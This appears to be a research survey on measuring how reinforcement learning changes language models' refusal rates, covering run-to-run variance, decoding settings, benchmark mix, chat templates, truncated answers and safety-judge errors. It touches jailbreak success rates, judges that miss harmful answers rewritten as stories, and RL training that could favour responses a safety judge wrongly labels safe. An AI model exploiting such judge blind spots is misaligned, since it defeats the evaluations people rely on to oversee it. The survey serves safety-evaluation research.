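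The three models answered the same questions and always chose the most probable token, so the whole spread in their results came from training. The standard deviation was 4.4 points. The paper gives the sampling error for 1,000 questions as ±3.4 points and describes the variation from training as roughly twice as large. If ±3.4 is a 95% margin, the standard error is 1.7 points and the ratio is closer to 2.5. Either way, an error bar based only on the questions would have left out most of the uncertainty. Three runs are also too few to estimate the spread precisely, and the paper's 95% interval for the standard deviation is 2.3 to 27.7 points.

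The low-scoring run's shortfall was uneven. It scored 35.6% on logic problems, against 56.2% and 54.0% for the other two runs, and it left out the requested answer line in 41% of responses, against 10% and 3%. But all three models almost always reasoned in Greek, and their typical reasoning length stayed between 132 and 152 words. Some habits were therefore much more stable than others across runs of the same recipe, and knowing the spread for one would not have helped to predict the spread for another.

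### An agent with two kinds of outcome

Sahu and Pandey (2026), in *Teach it to stop, not just to click*, tried to separate the sources of variation. They trained a 35-billion-parameter agent that operates copies of commercial websites from screenshots. The agent made a characteristic mistake on each site: on Fiverr it kept clicking after placing an order, on Shopify it left a required field empty, and on Indeed it never switched on the filter for remote jobs. The training for Fiverr and Indeed combined GRPO with imitation of corrections from a stronger model, while the main Shopify results came from SFT alone. They measured how often the trained agent took the corrective action on screens from new attempts.

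Each site had three separately collected batches of training data, and each batch was used for training runs with eight seeds. Because the variances of independent sources add, this design lets an analyst split the total variance by source. The table gives each component as a standard deviation in percentage points.

| Site | Average rate | Data batch | Seed | Remaining run-to-run variation | Choice of test screens |
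|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fiverr | 79% | 10 | 7 | 18 | 12 |
| Shopify | 72% | 10 | 6.5 | 13 | 13 |
| Indeed | 29% | 26 | 12 | 22 | 10 |

Sahu and Pandey report that the seed explained at most 10% of the variance on any site, and they conclude that reseeding is never the main source of variation. On Indeed, the hardest task, the data batch explained 48%. Testing the same trained model again gave the same result.

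In a grid like this, the seed component measures only whether a particular seed, such as seed 5, tends to do well on every batch of data. There is little reason to expect this, because the same random numbers act on different examples each time. If seed 5 helps on one batch and hurts on another, the difference goes into the remaining variation, along with the effects of hardware. Estimating how much a second run on the same data would differ therefore requires combining the seed component with the remaining variation. On Indeed this gives √(12² + 22²), or 25 points, about the same as the effect of a new batch of data. A study that repeats its runs on one fixed data set would miss the effect of a new batch.

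The Indeed results also seemed to fall into two groups. In a set of ten runs, about 40% clustered near a rate of 9% and 60% near 80%. When results split this way, few runs land near the average. Sahu and Pandey applied Hartigan's dip test, which checks whether data depart from a single peak, and obtained p = 0.07. They describe this as rejecting a single peak, but it falls short of the usual 5% level. A separate comparison of statistical models favoured two peaks more clearly. The evidence for two groups is suggestive, but it comes from ten runs on one task. A second agent, Fara-7B, learned the same correction in every run, so the task alone does not explain the failures.

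Sahu and Pandey withdrew two of their own claims after repeating their runs. They had claimed that more training examples steadily improved the agent, based on a single-seed curve that climbed from 47% to 82% as the number of examples rose from 4 to 16. With three data draws, the averages no longer rose steadily. They had also claimed that training could not teach the agent to use the Indeed filter, because the corrective click had appeared in 0 of 14 cases. Five later runs of the same method gave rates of 81%, 24%, 86%, 0% and 76% on new attempts, so the original negative result probably came from a bad run.

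This matters for refusals because runs could divide in the same way, and a single run that keeps or loses its refusals would show only one of the two outcomes. But the study measured whether an agent learned a new action, and most models have already learned to refuse before RL begins. Keeping an old behaviour may depend much less on luck than learning a new one.

### Does the spread in accuracy predict the spread in refusals?

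The 20 main GRPO runs by Feng and colleagues are the best available test, because the researchers measured both a rewarded ability and an unrewarded, safety-relevant behaviour that the models already had. SFT first taught the model to report when its solution had failed. The RL reward then depended only on solving the puzzle. After RL, the standard deviation across runs was 4.8 points for the share of puzzles solved and 18.9 points for the rate of admitting failure, about 3.9 times as large. For a second model, OLMo-2-1B, the ratio was 7.5.

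The average rate of admitting failure was 67.7% before RL and 62.8% after. Ten runs ended above the starting rate and ten below, with results ranging from 25.7% to 90.3%. A researcher who trained only one model could have reported a large gain or a large loss in honesty.

*Why2Speak* (2026) ran each of two RL objectives with three seeds and measured how strongly the model's behaviour depended on its reasoning. When the reward was for accuracy, the three seeds gave effects of +0.046, −0.070 and +0.110. Each effect was statistically significant within its own run, although the second had the opposite sign to the other two.

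Accuracy may vary less between runs than other behaviours because the reward pushes every run towards higher accuracy but lets the others drift. Feng and colleagues tested this with a harmless phrase, "Thanks for the question." When nothing in the prompt determined whether the model should use it, its frequency after RL ranged from 0 to 90% across runs. In another version, each prompt ended with one of two markers, and the model learned to use the phrase after only one of them. All 20 runs still followed this rule perfectly at step 150, and 19 did at step 300.

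Refusals could resemble either version. Safety training ties refusing to a cue, the harmful request, and a blatant request may be as clear a cue as the marker. Borderline requests and jailbreaks are weaker cues, so refusals of these are more likely to vary between runs. Admissions of failure are part of the answers that RL rewards and penalises, whereas refusals of harmful requests usually occur on prompts outside the RL data. RL might therefore not change refusals directly, though it could still change them through shared weights.

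The spread also depends on the KL penalty and the model family. A KL penalty holds runs closer to their common starting point. When Feng and colleagues applied one to failed but correctly formatted answers, the standard deviation across runs fell from 18.9 to 8.9 points for admitting failure and from 4.8 to 2.9 for solving puzzles. Their smaller tests with Gemma and Phi models did not show the same large spread.

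The starting rate also limits how far results can vary. A model that refuses 98% of requests has little room to refuse more, and small changes in its tendencies barely move the rate. Log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p), can be used to compare models at different rates. A small change in log-odds changes a rate p by about p(1 − p) times that amount. The standard deviation of 3.9 points from Fraser and colleagues, at a rate near 77.5%, corresponds to 0.22 in log-odds. In a model that refuses 95% of requests, the same variation in log-odds would give a standard deviation of only about 1 point. No study here shows that variation in log-odds stays constant across models, so this is only a guide.

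The table below puts the main results on a common scale. The figures for Li Chen and colleagues and for Fraser and colleagues were converted from published ranges.

| Study | Training | Outcome | Standard deviation between runs, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li Chen and colleagues | GRPO | Clicking accuracy | 0.2 to 0.5 |
| Shan and colleagues | GRPO | Average mathematics score | 0.4 |
| Kirouane and Petrocheilos | SFT | Accuracy in Greek | 4.4 |
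| Feng and colleagues | GRPO | Puzzles solved | 4.8 |
| *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* | SFT and DPO | Failure to refuse jailbreaks | About 2 |
| Fraser and colleagues | SFT | Harmful compliance | About 4 in the most extreme case |
| Feng and colleagues | GRPO | Admitting failure | 18.9 |
| Sahu and Pandey | GRPO with imitation | Corrective action on the hardest task | 25 on the same data |

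A small spread in accuracy is therefore weak evidence of a small spread in refusals. A spread of 2 to 4 points is a reasonable first guess for a refusal rate after RL, but that figure comes from SFT and DPO. The results for admitting failure show that the true spread after RL could be several times larger.

Even the lower guesses make the results of Cho and colleagues less certain. After RLVR, their 32-billion-parameter model gave harmful answers to I-BeaverTails prompts 5.8 percentage points more often, a rise of almost four standard errors when only the prompts count as random. A run-to-run standard deviation of 2 points would increase the standard error from 1.5 to 2.5 points, making the rise 2.3 standard errors. The log-odds conversion gives a standard deviation of 3 points for this model, which would make the rise 1.7 standard errors, below the usual threshold for significance. The fall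 of 24.6 points after training with REINFORCE++ is much harder to explain by chance. It would still be more than four standard errors with the run-to-run standard deviation of about 5 points that the same conversion gives for that result. But if harmful compliance varied between runs as widely as admissions of failure did, with a standard deviation of 19 points, even that fall would be only 1.3 standard errors.

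## How much does the measured refusal rate move when the model stays the same and the test changes?

A fixed model's measured refusal rate depends on how the test is designed. Some design choices add random noise that averages out over many prompts. Others shift the whole result, which matters most when the shift differs between the starting checkpoint and the RL-trained model.

### Sampling the answers again

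In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) gave 876 harmful prompts to four chat models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. Each model answered every prompt 20 times, using five random seeds at each of four temperatures, and a judge labelled each answer as refusal, partial help or compliance. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of prompts received more than one label. This includes prompts that only varied between refusal and partial help, so fewer switched between refusal and full compliance. Requests for copyrighted text, such as song lyrics, were among the least stable.

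Flips on individual prompts can be common while the average barely moves. One reason is that 20 attempts make rare outcomes visible: a prompt with a 5% chance of compliance has a 64% chance of producing both outcomes. The other is that independent flips largely cancel out. If pᵢ is the chance that the model refuses prompt i, and it answers each of n fixed prompts once, the standard deviation of the measured refusal rate is

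√(Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)) / n

Suppose that 219 of Larsen's 876 prompts, a quarter, are unstable. The standard deviation of the measured refusal rate is largest, at 0.8 points, if the model refuses each of them exactly half the time. It falls to 0.5 points if the model refuses each of them 90% of the time. Xie and colleagues also found little variation when they ran SORRY-Bench three times on each of 26 open models.

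Changing the temperature can distort the measured rate more, because it may push many prompts in the same direction. Larsen measured the lowest compliance at the highest temperature, 3.0% compared with 5.9% over all settings, and suggests that the answers had become less coherent. Xie and colleagues compared a temperature of 0.7 with greedy decoding, in which the model always takes the most probable token. Compliance changed by −3 to +5 percentage points across six models. They reasonably call this close agreement for a benchmark on which models range from under 10% to over 90%, but 5 points is as large as many of the changes that papers attribute to RL. Both checkpoints therefore need the same temperature, even if their developers recommend different ones.

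Greedy decoding can hide large changes in the probability of refusal and exaggerate small ones, even though it seems to remove the noise. Suppose a model's first token decides whether it refuses. If RL lowers the probability of a refusing token from 95% to 55%, greedy decoding still gives a refusal, but a drop from 51% to 49% changes the result from refusal to compliance.

Taking the majority label over several samples has the same defect. Larsen recommends at least three samples per prompt, because the majority label of three matched the majority label of all 20 for 95.0% of prompts, compared with 92.4% for a single sample. Majority voting is sensible for classifying a particular prompt, but averaging the labels is better for measuring a refusal rate, since a model that complies 30% of the time with each of 100 prompts would have a majority-vote compliance rate of zero.

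Greedy decoding is not fully repeatable either. Larsen found that 9.5% of prompts changed label between seeds at temperature 0, probably because of the same rounding differences that make training runs diverge. Latif and colleagues evaluated the same checkpoints twice with greedy decoding and matching recorded settings. GRPO appeared to raise VibeThinker-3B's unsafe rate by 3.0 points in one evaluation and lower it by 5.5 points in the other. They based their main results on eight sampled responses per prompt instead.

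Researchers who use greedy decoding can report how many prompts changed from refusal to compliance and how many changed the other way, which lets readers run a paired analysis. *SafeStart* (2026), which studies models running with fewer active components, reports these counts for 472 harmful requests.

Reasoning models write out their thinking before they answer, and much of the randomness in whether they refuse comes from the early part of that thinking. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) found that for some prompts, opening sentences with similar meanings led to entirely different outcomes. Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026), in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, fixed the first 20% of a model's reasoning and sampled eight endings, which rarely differed in whether the model refused. An experimenter who samples several answers from one piece of reasoning will therefore underestimate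 the noise. Sampling new reasoning for each answer avoids this.

### Which requests are in the test

Xie and colleagues mapped ten earlier test sets onto their 44 categories and found about a third as many requests about self-harm as about fraud. Such imbalances affect the measured refusal rate because refusal varies widely by topic. Across 56 models, average compliance was 9% to 11% for harassment, child-related crimes and sexual crimes, but 74% to 80% for legal advice and for promoting religious or ethical beliefs.

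An unbalanced test can still give a fair before-and-after comparison if RL has the same effect in every category. If the effect differs between categories, the mix of prompts can determine whether the measured refusal rate rises or falls. Suppose RL raises the refusal rate by 6 percentage points for fraud and lowers it by 6 for self-harm. A test with three fraud prompts for every self-harm prompt would show a rise of 3 points, a test with the opposite ratio would show a fall of 3, and a balanced test would show no change.

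Latif and colleagues report a possible real case in which the direction of RL's effect depends on the benchmark. They tested a 7-billion-parameter version of Olmo 3 that its developers had trained with RL on mathematics, starting directly from the base model. On 1,200 prompts from AILuminate, this version gave unsafe answers more often than the base model (39.2% against 35.4%). On SORRY-Bench, it gave them less often (35.1% against 39.0%). If the samples are treated as independent, these changes are only 1.9 and 1.2 standard errors from zero, but they differ from each other by 7.7 points, or about two standard errors. The evidence is modest, especially because this is the most striking contrast among several checkpoints. Still, a paper that used only one of these benchmarks could have reported either an increase or a decrease in unsafe answers.

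Near-duplicates make a test smaller than it looks. If n prompts come in groups of m rewordings, and outcomes within a group have correlation ρ, the test carries about as much information as

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent prompts. With 400 prompts in groups of four and a correlation of 0.6, that is 143. The standard error of a 90% refusal rate then grows from 1.5 to 2.5 points.

A test can also be too easy to reveal a change. In *Keeping LLMs Aligned After Fine-tuning*, Lyu, Zhao and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-2-7B-chat on school-level mathematics problems with three seeds, using supervised fine-tuning, not RL. The rate of seriously harmful answers rose only from 0.19% to 0.26% on AdvBench, which has 520 blunt harmful commands, but from 2.75% to 11.00% on DirectHarm4, which has 400 requests. They had built DirectHarm4 from four categories that tended to elicit more harmful answers after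 fine-tuning. This makes it sensitive, but it probably exaggerates the damage to an average harmful request.

This ceiling effect occurs because the same change in log-odds moves a refusal rate less when the rate is near 100%. If RL halves the odds of refusal, a rate of 99.5% falls only to 99.0%, a difference of two prompts in 400, whereas a rate of 70% falls to 54%. Ri and colleagues used only harder prompts, 2,000 from the WildJailbreak collection and 500 from FORTRESS, because their models already scored near the maximum on the standard sets. *Worldviews in Large Language Models* (2026) omits two Claude models from a comparison of safety scores because both scored at the ceiling in both conditions.

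Harder prompts can create the opposite problem. Latif and colleagues rewrote requests in 20 styles, and the most effective style raised compliance to between 97.9% and 99.1% in all four sizes of Qwen3 with reasoning switched on. A test of only such prompts could hardly detect a further loss of refusals. The most informative prompts are those the starting checkpoint sometimes refuses.

Choosing prompts based on a model's earlier responses biases the measured refusal rate. Suppose a model always refuses 300 prompts and refuses another 100 half the time. An experimenter who asks each prompt once and keeps only those refused will have about 350, with an apparent refusal rate of 100%. Asking the same model these prompts again will give about 325 refusals, or 93%. If the second round comes after RL, this 7-point fall will look like an effect of training.

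### Rankings that change between benchmarks

A much larger study, *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026), compared whole benchmarks. It tested six leading models, each called directly and through three scaffolds (programs that organise a task into several calls to the model). In the final analysis of 60,112 scored answers from four benchmarks, the choice of benchmark explained 15.1% of the variation in outcomes, and the scaffold explained 0.5%.

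An earlier blog post on the study, *I Used Safety Benchmarks to Test Agentic Scaffolding*, said that the models' safety rankings "reverse completely" between benchmarks. The revised paper's results support a weaker claim, that the rankings change but do not fully reverse. In a smaller experiment with five of the models and multiple-choice questions, GPT-5.2 came last on social bias and first on resisting sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user, but Claude Opus 4.6 came second on both. The post also ranked Gemini last on resisting sycophancy, with only 6% of its answers resisting the user's opinion. The revised paper excludes those answers because a different version of Gemini had produced them.

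Three of the four benchmarks measure bias, truthfulness and sycophancy, not refusal. The fourth combines XSTest and OR-Bench, and 375 of its 500 prompts are harmless requests that a model should answer. A model can reasonably rank high on one of these properties and low on another. The study is therefore good evidence against a single overall safety score, but it doesn't show that two tests that use harmful requests would rank models differently.

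One intervention can have opposite effects on different measures. A scaffold called map-reduce, which splits a question into parts and combines the answers, lowered truthfulness scores by 19.3 points but raised scores on the XSTest and OR-Bench prompts. An RL study that averaged such measures into one figure could report little change even if the individual measures had moved a lot in opposite directions.

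### System prompts and chat templates

The text around a request can matter as much as the request. In 2024, Xie and colleagues tested five models with different system prompts, the instructions a model reads before the user's message. They also tested each model with a wrong chat template, made by removing the template's markers. The table shows the percentage of SORRY-Bench requests that each model fulfilled.

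| Model | No system prompt | Prompt stressing safety | Prompt stressing helpfulness | Wrong template |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 22 | 9 | 11 | 22 |
| Llama-3-70B | 35 | 19 | 34 | 33 |
| Llama-2-7B | 14 | 2 | 10 | 44 |
| Llama-2-70B | 12 | 4 | 7 | 28 |
| Gemma-7B | 18 | 11 | 15 | 26 |

Adding a system prompt lowered compliance by 2 to 16 points, even when the prompt mentioned only helpfulness. Using the wrong template raised compliance by 8 to 30 points in the Llama 2 and Gemma models but had almost no effect on Llama 3. As a result, Llama-2-7B complied less often than Llama-3-8B with the correct templates (14% against 22%) but twice as often without them (44% against 22%).

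These models are now old, but newer ones have an extra setting that can change refusals. Hybrid models such as Qwen3 can reason at length before answering or answer at once, depending on control text in the prompt, so researchers can compare the two modes with the same weights. *When Models Outthink Their Safety* (2025) did so with 2,000 WildJailbreak requests. Switching thinking on raised the rate of harmful answers from 35.4% to 41.4% in the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3, from 32.3% to 35.6% at 14 billion, and from 30.9% to 41.5% at 32 billion. Latif and colleagues used other prompts and smaller models, and found increases of 1.7 to 9.1 points. The smallest increase, in the 8-billion-parameter model, just missed significance (p = 0.054).

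The direction is less settled than these two studies suggest. *SafeRBench* (2025) found that thinking made the smallest and largest Qwen3 models riskier but made medium-sized ones safer. Ri and colleagues tested four models from different families and labelled each prompt by the majority of 32 answers in each mode. Between 70% and 97% of prompts had the same label in both modes. The labels that changed tended to move towards compliance in three of the models and towards refusal in gpt-oss-20b.

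Turning thinking off also doesn't always stop a model from reasoning. *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking* describes Qwen3-8B leaving its reasoning section empty in no-thinking mode and then writing phrases such as "wait" in the answer. If a researcher tests the starting checkpoint with thinking off and the RL-trained model with it on, the setting alone could produce a difference of up to about 10 points in the measured refusal rate.

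### When the template suits one checkpoint better

Using the same template before and after RL removes that error but leaves a subtler one. During RL, the model writes all its answers under one template. The changes it learns may be stronger under that template than under others, so the size of the measured effect depends on how closely the test resembles the training.

Lyu and colleagues provide the clearest measurements, although these also come from supervised fine-tuning. They trained separate copies of Llama-2-7B-chat on mathematics, each with one of several templates, and tested every copy with all of the templates. The table gives the percentage of seriously harmful answers on DirectHarm4 for three of the templates, averaged over three seeds. The "Alpaca" template adds a short standard instruction to the plain chat format.

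| Template during fine-tuning | Tested with Alpaca chat | Tested with plain chat | Tested with chat and a safety prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 4.8 | 2.8 | 0.0 |
| Alpaca chat | 46.4 | 8.1 | 1.0 |
| Plain chat | 20.5 | 11.0 | 1.1 |
| Chat and a safety prompt | 18.9 | 6.8 | 18.1 |

Fine-tuning with the Alpaca template appears to have raised the rate of harmful answers by 42, 5 or 1 points, depending only on the template used in the test. The largest standard deviation between seeds in this table is 4.1 points, so seed noise can't explain the difference.

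Every fine-tuned model in the table looks worse than the starting checkpoint under every test template, but the ranking of two recipes depends on the template. Under plain chat, training with the safety prompt looks better than training without it (6.8% against 11.0%). With the safety prompt present at test time, it looks far worse (18.1% against 1.1%). A researcher who tested under only one of these templates would have confidently recommended a recipe that looks worse under the other.

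Some evidence suggests that RL has the same problem. Latif and colleagues included a safety instruction in every prompt while they trained VibeThinker-3B, then removed it for the final test. The GRPO run had the highest average training reward of their three methods, yet its unsafe rate in the final test was almost the same as before training. The model may have learned to be safer only when the instruction was present, but the test also used different prompts and decoding settings, which could have affected the result.

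The apparent effect of RL could change sign depending on the test template. As an invented example, suppose an instruction-tuned model has learned to refuse mainly within its official chat template. Its developers then run RL on mathematics with a bare template that has no role labels. The researcher measures each checkpoint's refusal rate under both templates.

| | Official chat template | Bare RL template | Change of template |
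|---|---|---|---|
| Starting checkpoint | 94% | 78% | −16 points |
| After RL | 88% | 86% | −2 points |
| Apparent effect of RL | −6 points | +8 points | |

The starting checkpoint refuses less under the bare template because its training included few conversations in that format. RL makes the format familiar, so refusals recover there, but the same weight changes slightly weaken refusals under the official template. With 400 prompts, each apparent effect would be about three standard errors from zero even in an unpaired analysis. Two papers using different templates could therefore report opposite effects of RL on refusals, and both measurements would be correct.

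The interaction is the difference between the two effects, here 8 − (−6) = 14 points. Averaging the effects gives +1 point, which is wrong for both templates. Testing each model under its "own" template is also misleading, because the fall of 8 points, from 94% to 86%, would combine the change in weights with the change in template.

The refusal rate measured with the official template is the most relevant to what users of a chat product would experience. A claim that RL damaged the model's ability to refuse needs measurements with both templates, because the damage might appear with only one. Cho and colleagues used only one template, which leaves some doubt about their results.

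### Answers that run out of space

Every test limits answer length, and RL on reasoning tasks often makes answers longer. Under the SORRY-Bench definition, a response cut off in the middle of harmless-looking reasoning counts as a refusal. Xie and colleagues used a limit of 1,024 tokens, which is short for a model that reasons at length.

Truncation can make a model look safer after RL even if its true refusal rate hasn't changed. Suppose that, without a length limit, the checkpoints before and after RL would each refuse 320 of 400 requests and comply with 80. The starting checkpoint's responses all fit within the limit. After RL, the refusals still fit, but half of the compliant responses are cut off before any harmful content appears. Counting these 40 responses as refusals raises the refusal rate from 80% to 90%. Excluding them still understates the rate of harmful responses, because 40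 of the remaining 360 are harmful, or 11%, instead of the true 20%.

A token limit can cut off far more answers from one model than from another in the same study. In Gringras's experiment, a configuration error limited every call to 1,024 tokens, although the plan had allowed 2,048 for scaffolds. On the XSTest and OR-Bench prompts, the final call reached at least 1,000 tokens in 42% of Gemini 3 Pro's logged responses and in 1.7% of GPT-5.2's. Some of these responses may have been complete, but the limit clearly affected Gemini 3 Pro more. The same difference could appear between two checkpoints of one model if RL lengthens its reasoning.

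Even a single project can score the same response inconsistently. When Latif and colleagues selected training prompts for GRPO, their software labelled a cut-off response with no final answer as safe, but during training the same response earned a reward of zero, the lowest possible. Their judge was also given only the first 4,000 and last 2,000 characters of a long text, so it could miss harmful content in the middle.

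The result also depends on whether the test counts harmful content in the reasoning. The increases Latif and colleagues found when they switched on thinking in Qwen3 cover only the final answers. Counting harmful content in either the reasoning or the answer gave larger increases, of 5.2 to 13.4 points. Under this broader definition, a response can be unsafe even if it never reaches an answer.

One remedy for cut-off responses is to force an answer. Ri and colleagues allowed 16,384 tokens of reasoning, then inserted the end-of-reasoning marker and gave the model up to 1,024 more tokens to reply. This produced a response to judge for every prompt, though a forced answer may differ from the one the model would have reached by itself. *TAF-MED* (2026), a study of medical conversations, keeps cut-off responses in its main analysis and repeats the analysis without them.

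A researcher can also count all the missing answers as safe, then all as harmful, to find the full range of possible results. For VibeThinker-3B on AILuminate, that range runs from 11.7% to 47.8%, which is so wide that a change of a few points after RL means little.

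## Can errors by the judge create or hide a change?

A judge can mislabel even a complete response. If it makes different mistakes before and after RL, those mistakes can create an apparent change in the measured rate or hide a real change in the model's behaviour.

### What a judge measures

Some judges search a response for stock refusal phrases. Others check whether the model did what the user requested, and others check whether the result could cause harm. These judges can disagree about the same response. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that was asked for fake news and wrote an absurd headline about a pizza-powered Tesla, with a note that it was false. If the note said "this story is not true", a wording judge would label the response a refusal when using a common list of 37 refusal phrases, because the list includes "is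 not". A compliance judge could label it compliance, because the model wrote the headline. A harm judge would probably label it harmless, because nobody would believe the headline.

One way to distinguish refusal from the absence of harmful content is to ask the judge about each separately. In *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (2026), the judge answers one question about whether the response refuses and another about whether it contains useful harmful detail.

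Wan and colleagues gave eight automated judges the same 1,040 responses from two older Llama chat models under a jailbreak attack. One of the researchers also labelled every response by hand, and found harm in 4.2% of Llama-2's responses and 5.0% of Llama-3's. The HarmBench classifier gave rates of 4.4% and 1.9%, which made Llama-3 look safer than Llama-2, while OpenAI's Moderation tool gave 3.5% and 7.7%, which suggested the opposite. Some of this disagreement comes from different definitions of harm, since most of the harmful Llama-3 responses that HarmBench missed were fake news or fake reviews. The judges also made errors. For example, the Moderation tool, which was given only the response and not the request, flagged refusals that mentioned bombs.

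Small choices in how the judge is set up can also change the measured rate of harm. When a judge scored harm from 1 to 5, counting scores of 3 and above gave a rate of 4.6%, and counting only 5s gave 1.3%. In *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026), the same judge model reported more harm when its instructions called it a "seasoned content safety specialist" than when they used equivalent descriptions. A before-and-after comparison therefore needs the same judge version, instructions and cutoff for both checkpoints.

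### From judge errors to a false change

Let p be the true harmful compliance rate. The judge's sensitivity, Se, is the share of harmful responses that it labels harmful. Its specificity, Sp, is the share of harmless responses that it labels harmless, so 1 − Sp is its false-positive rate. The judge correctly flags a share p·Se of all responses and wrongly flags a share (1 − p)(1 − Sp). The measured rate is the sum:

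q = p·Se + (1 − p)(1 − Sp)

If the judge has the same error rates before and after RL, subtracting one measured rate from the other gives

q(after) − q(before) = (Se + Sp − 1) · (p(after) − p(before))

If the judge's sensitivity (Se) and specificity (Sp) are the same before and after training, the measured change is the true change multiplied by Se + Sp − 1, known as Youden's J. The judge's errors can then shrink a change but can't create one. J is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that guesses. With a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.95, J is 0.85, so a true rise of 4 points appears as 3.4.

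Errors by the judge can create or hide a change if their rates differ before and after RL. Suppose a model's true harmful compliance rate stays at 10% and the judge's sensitivity stays at 0.9, but the judge's false-positive rate rises from 5% to 12%. The measured compliance rate would then rise from 13.5% to 19.8%.

| | Harmful and flagged | Harmless but flagged | Measured rate |
|---|---|---|---|
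| Before RL | 0.10 × 0.90 = 9.0% | 0.90 × 0.05 = 4.5% | 13.5% |
| After RL | 0.10 × 0.90 = 9.0% | 0.90 × 0.12 = 10.8% | 19.8% |

The measured rate rises by 6.3 points although the model is no more harmful. With 400 prompts, an unpaired test puts this rise 2.4 standard errors from zero, which is significant at the usual level. Testing more prompts makes the mistake look more certain, because with 4,000 the same rise would be 7.6 standard errors from zero.

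When harmful responses are rare, false positives matter most, because most responses are harmless and could be mislabeled. In this example, a 7-point change in sensitivity would move the measured rate by only 0.7 points. A large loss of sensitivity can still hide a real increase in harmful compliance. If the true rate rose from 10% to 16% while sensitivity fell from 0.90 to 0.58, and the false-positive rate stayed at 5%, the measured rate would remain at 13.5%.

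Differences of this size occur between models. The counts Wan and colleagues report imply that the HarmBench classifier caught 17 of 22 harmful responses from Llama-2 (77%) but only 10 of 26 from Llama-3 (38%). The Moderation tool's false-positive rate was about 2% for Llama-2 and 7% for Llama-3. Two checkpoints of one model are probably more alike than these two models, so a judge's error rates may differ less between them.

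### Why RL could change a judge's errors

RL can change how a model writes, most obviously the length of its answers, as well as what it is willing to do. The phrase list that Wan and colleagues used includes "never", "cannot" and "is not", which are common in ordinary prose. Suppose, for illustration, that each hundred words of a compliant answer has an independent 10% chance of containing a listed phrase. A judge that searches for these phrases would then label 10% of compliant 100-word answers as refusals, but 65% of compliant 1,000-word answers. RL that made answers longer would therefore seem to make the model refuse more, even if its willingness to comply had not changed.

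Judges that assess meaning can also misjudge long answers. In the same study, the HarmBench classifier received only the first 1,500 characters of each response, so it would miss harmful instructions that came after a long preamble. Length may matter less to a judge that receives the whole response. *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026) found a weak correlation (0.21) between the length of a refusal and its harm score, and a training method that produced much longer refusals than another received the same rounded average score.

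The evidence on style is stronger. *Know Thy Judge* (2025) used a language model to rewrite responses in different styles while keeping their meaning. A storytelling style raised the share of harmful responses that judges missed by 24 points for the HarmBench classifier, 20 for ShieldGemma and 12 for WildGuard. With Llama Guard, it instead raised the share of harmless responses flagged as harmful by 6 points. Bullet points made every judge slightly more accurate.

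Training can also change the form of a refusal. *An Embarrassingly Simple Defense Against LLM Abliteration Attacks* (Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues, 2025) used supervised fine-tuning to teach models to begin with a neutral overview of the topic, then refuse and explain why. The study's own judge scored the fine-tuned Llama-2 model as refusing 100% of harmful requests, the same as before fine-tuning. A judge that checked only the opening words would have found almost no refusals, and a strict harm judge might have flagged overviews such as an explanation of how email spoofing works.

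The risk is greater if the RL reward comes from a safety judge. Training then favours any response the judge wrongly labels safe, and a test with the same judge can't reveal the problem. None of these studies measured a judge's error rates on one model before and after RL, so the typical size of the effect is unknown.

### How accurate are safety judges?

The most pessimistic audit is *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), which collected 6,642 human labels for four open models' responses to plain harmful requests and four kinds of attack. It compared four judges with the human labels on a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses, and their accuracy was often close to the 50% expected from guessing. On responses to plain requests, the HarmBench classifier was right 45% of the time for Llama-3.1-8B and 58% for a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model.

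These figures don't show that judges are useless in general, because the humans labelled only responses that another judge, StrongREJECT, had already flagged as harmful. According to the humans, only 1,437 of these (22%) were harmful, and StrongREJECT had mislabelled the rest. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 responses are harmful, and that a judge has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.95. It labels 945 responses correctly, and the responses it flags include 90 harmful and 45 harmless ones. If humans check equal numbers of the harmful and harmless flagged responses, a second judge that gives the same labels as the first will score 50% on them, even though it is 94.5% accurate on all 1,000.

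The study also didn't check the responses that StrongREJECT passed as safe, so it doesn't measure how many harmful responses StrongREJECT missed. It therefore can't provide the sensitivity and specificity that the error formula requires. It is better evidence that a judge's accuracy depends on which model wrote the responses, because it selected responses the same way for every model.

Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, avoided this selection but had no human labels for their main comparison. They ran ten attacks on 25 models and used both StrongREJECT and the HarmBench classifier to judge all 5.27 million responses. The gap between the attack success rates from the two judges reached 25 points for some attacks and 24 for some models. It also varied widely among four models derived from the same Mistral 7B model, and comparing these models is similar to comparing checkpoints.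 StrongREJECT defines success more strictly, which could explain a constant gap but could not by itself explain why the gap changes so much from model to model.

In that comparison, an attack counts as successful if the judge flags any one of many attempts, which magnifies false positives. A judge with a 1% false-positive rate has a 63% chance of flagging at least one of 100 harmless responses. A study that samples many answers and counts the worst one has the same problem.

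Beyer and colleagues also re-examined a published comparison of OpenAI's o1 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 313 harmful prompts. An automated judge rated o1 as safe on 87.5% and Claude on 78.9%, a significant difference (p = 0.004). Human labels gave 92% and 90%, a difference that was not significant (p = 0.38). The judge's unequal errors on the two models appear to account for more than 6 points of the nearly 9-point gap, though the automated figures are estimates from a chart.

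Other validations are much more reassuring. In *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026), Bosco and Srinivasan checked their judge, Llama Guard 3, on responses from their own experiments. Two raters separately labelled 300 responses without seeing the model, the experimental condition or the judge's label. The judge matched the raters on 94.8% of the 97 responses that had both a stored judge label and a human label the raters agreed on. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance on a scale where 1 is perfect, was 0.90. This comparison excludes the 34 of 300 responses on which the raters disagreed, so it probably overstates the judge's accuracy.

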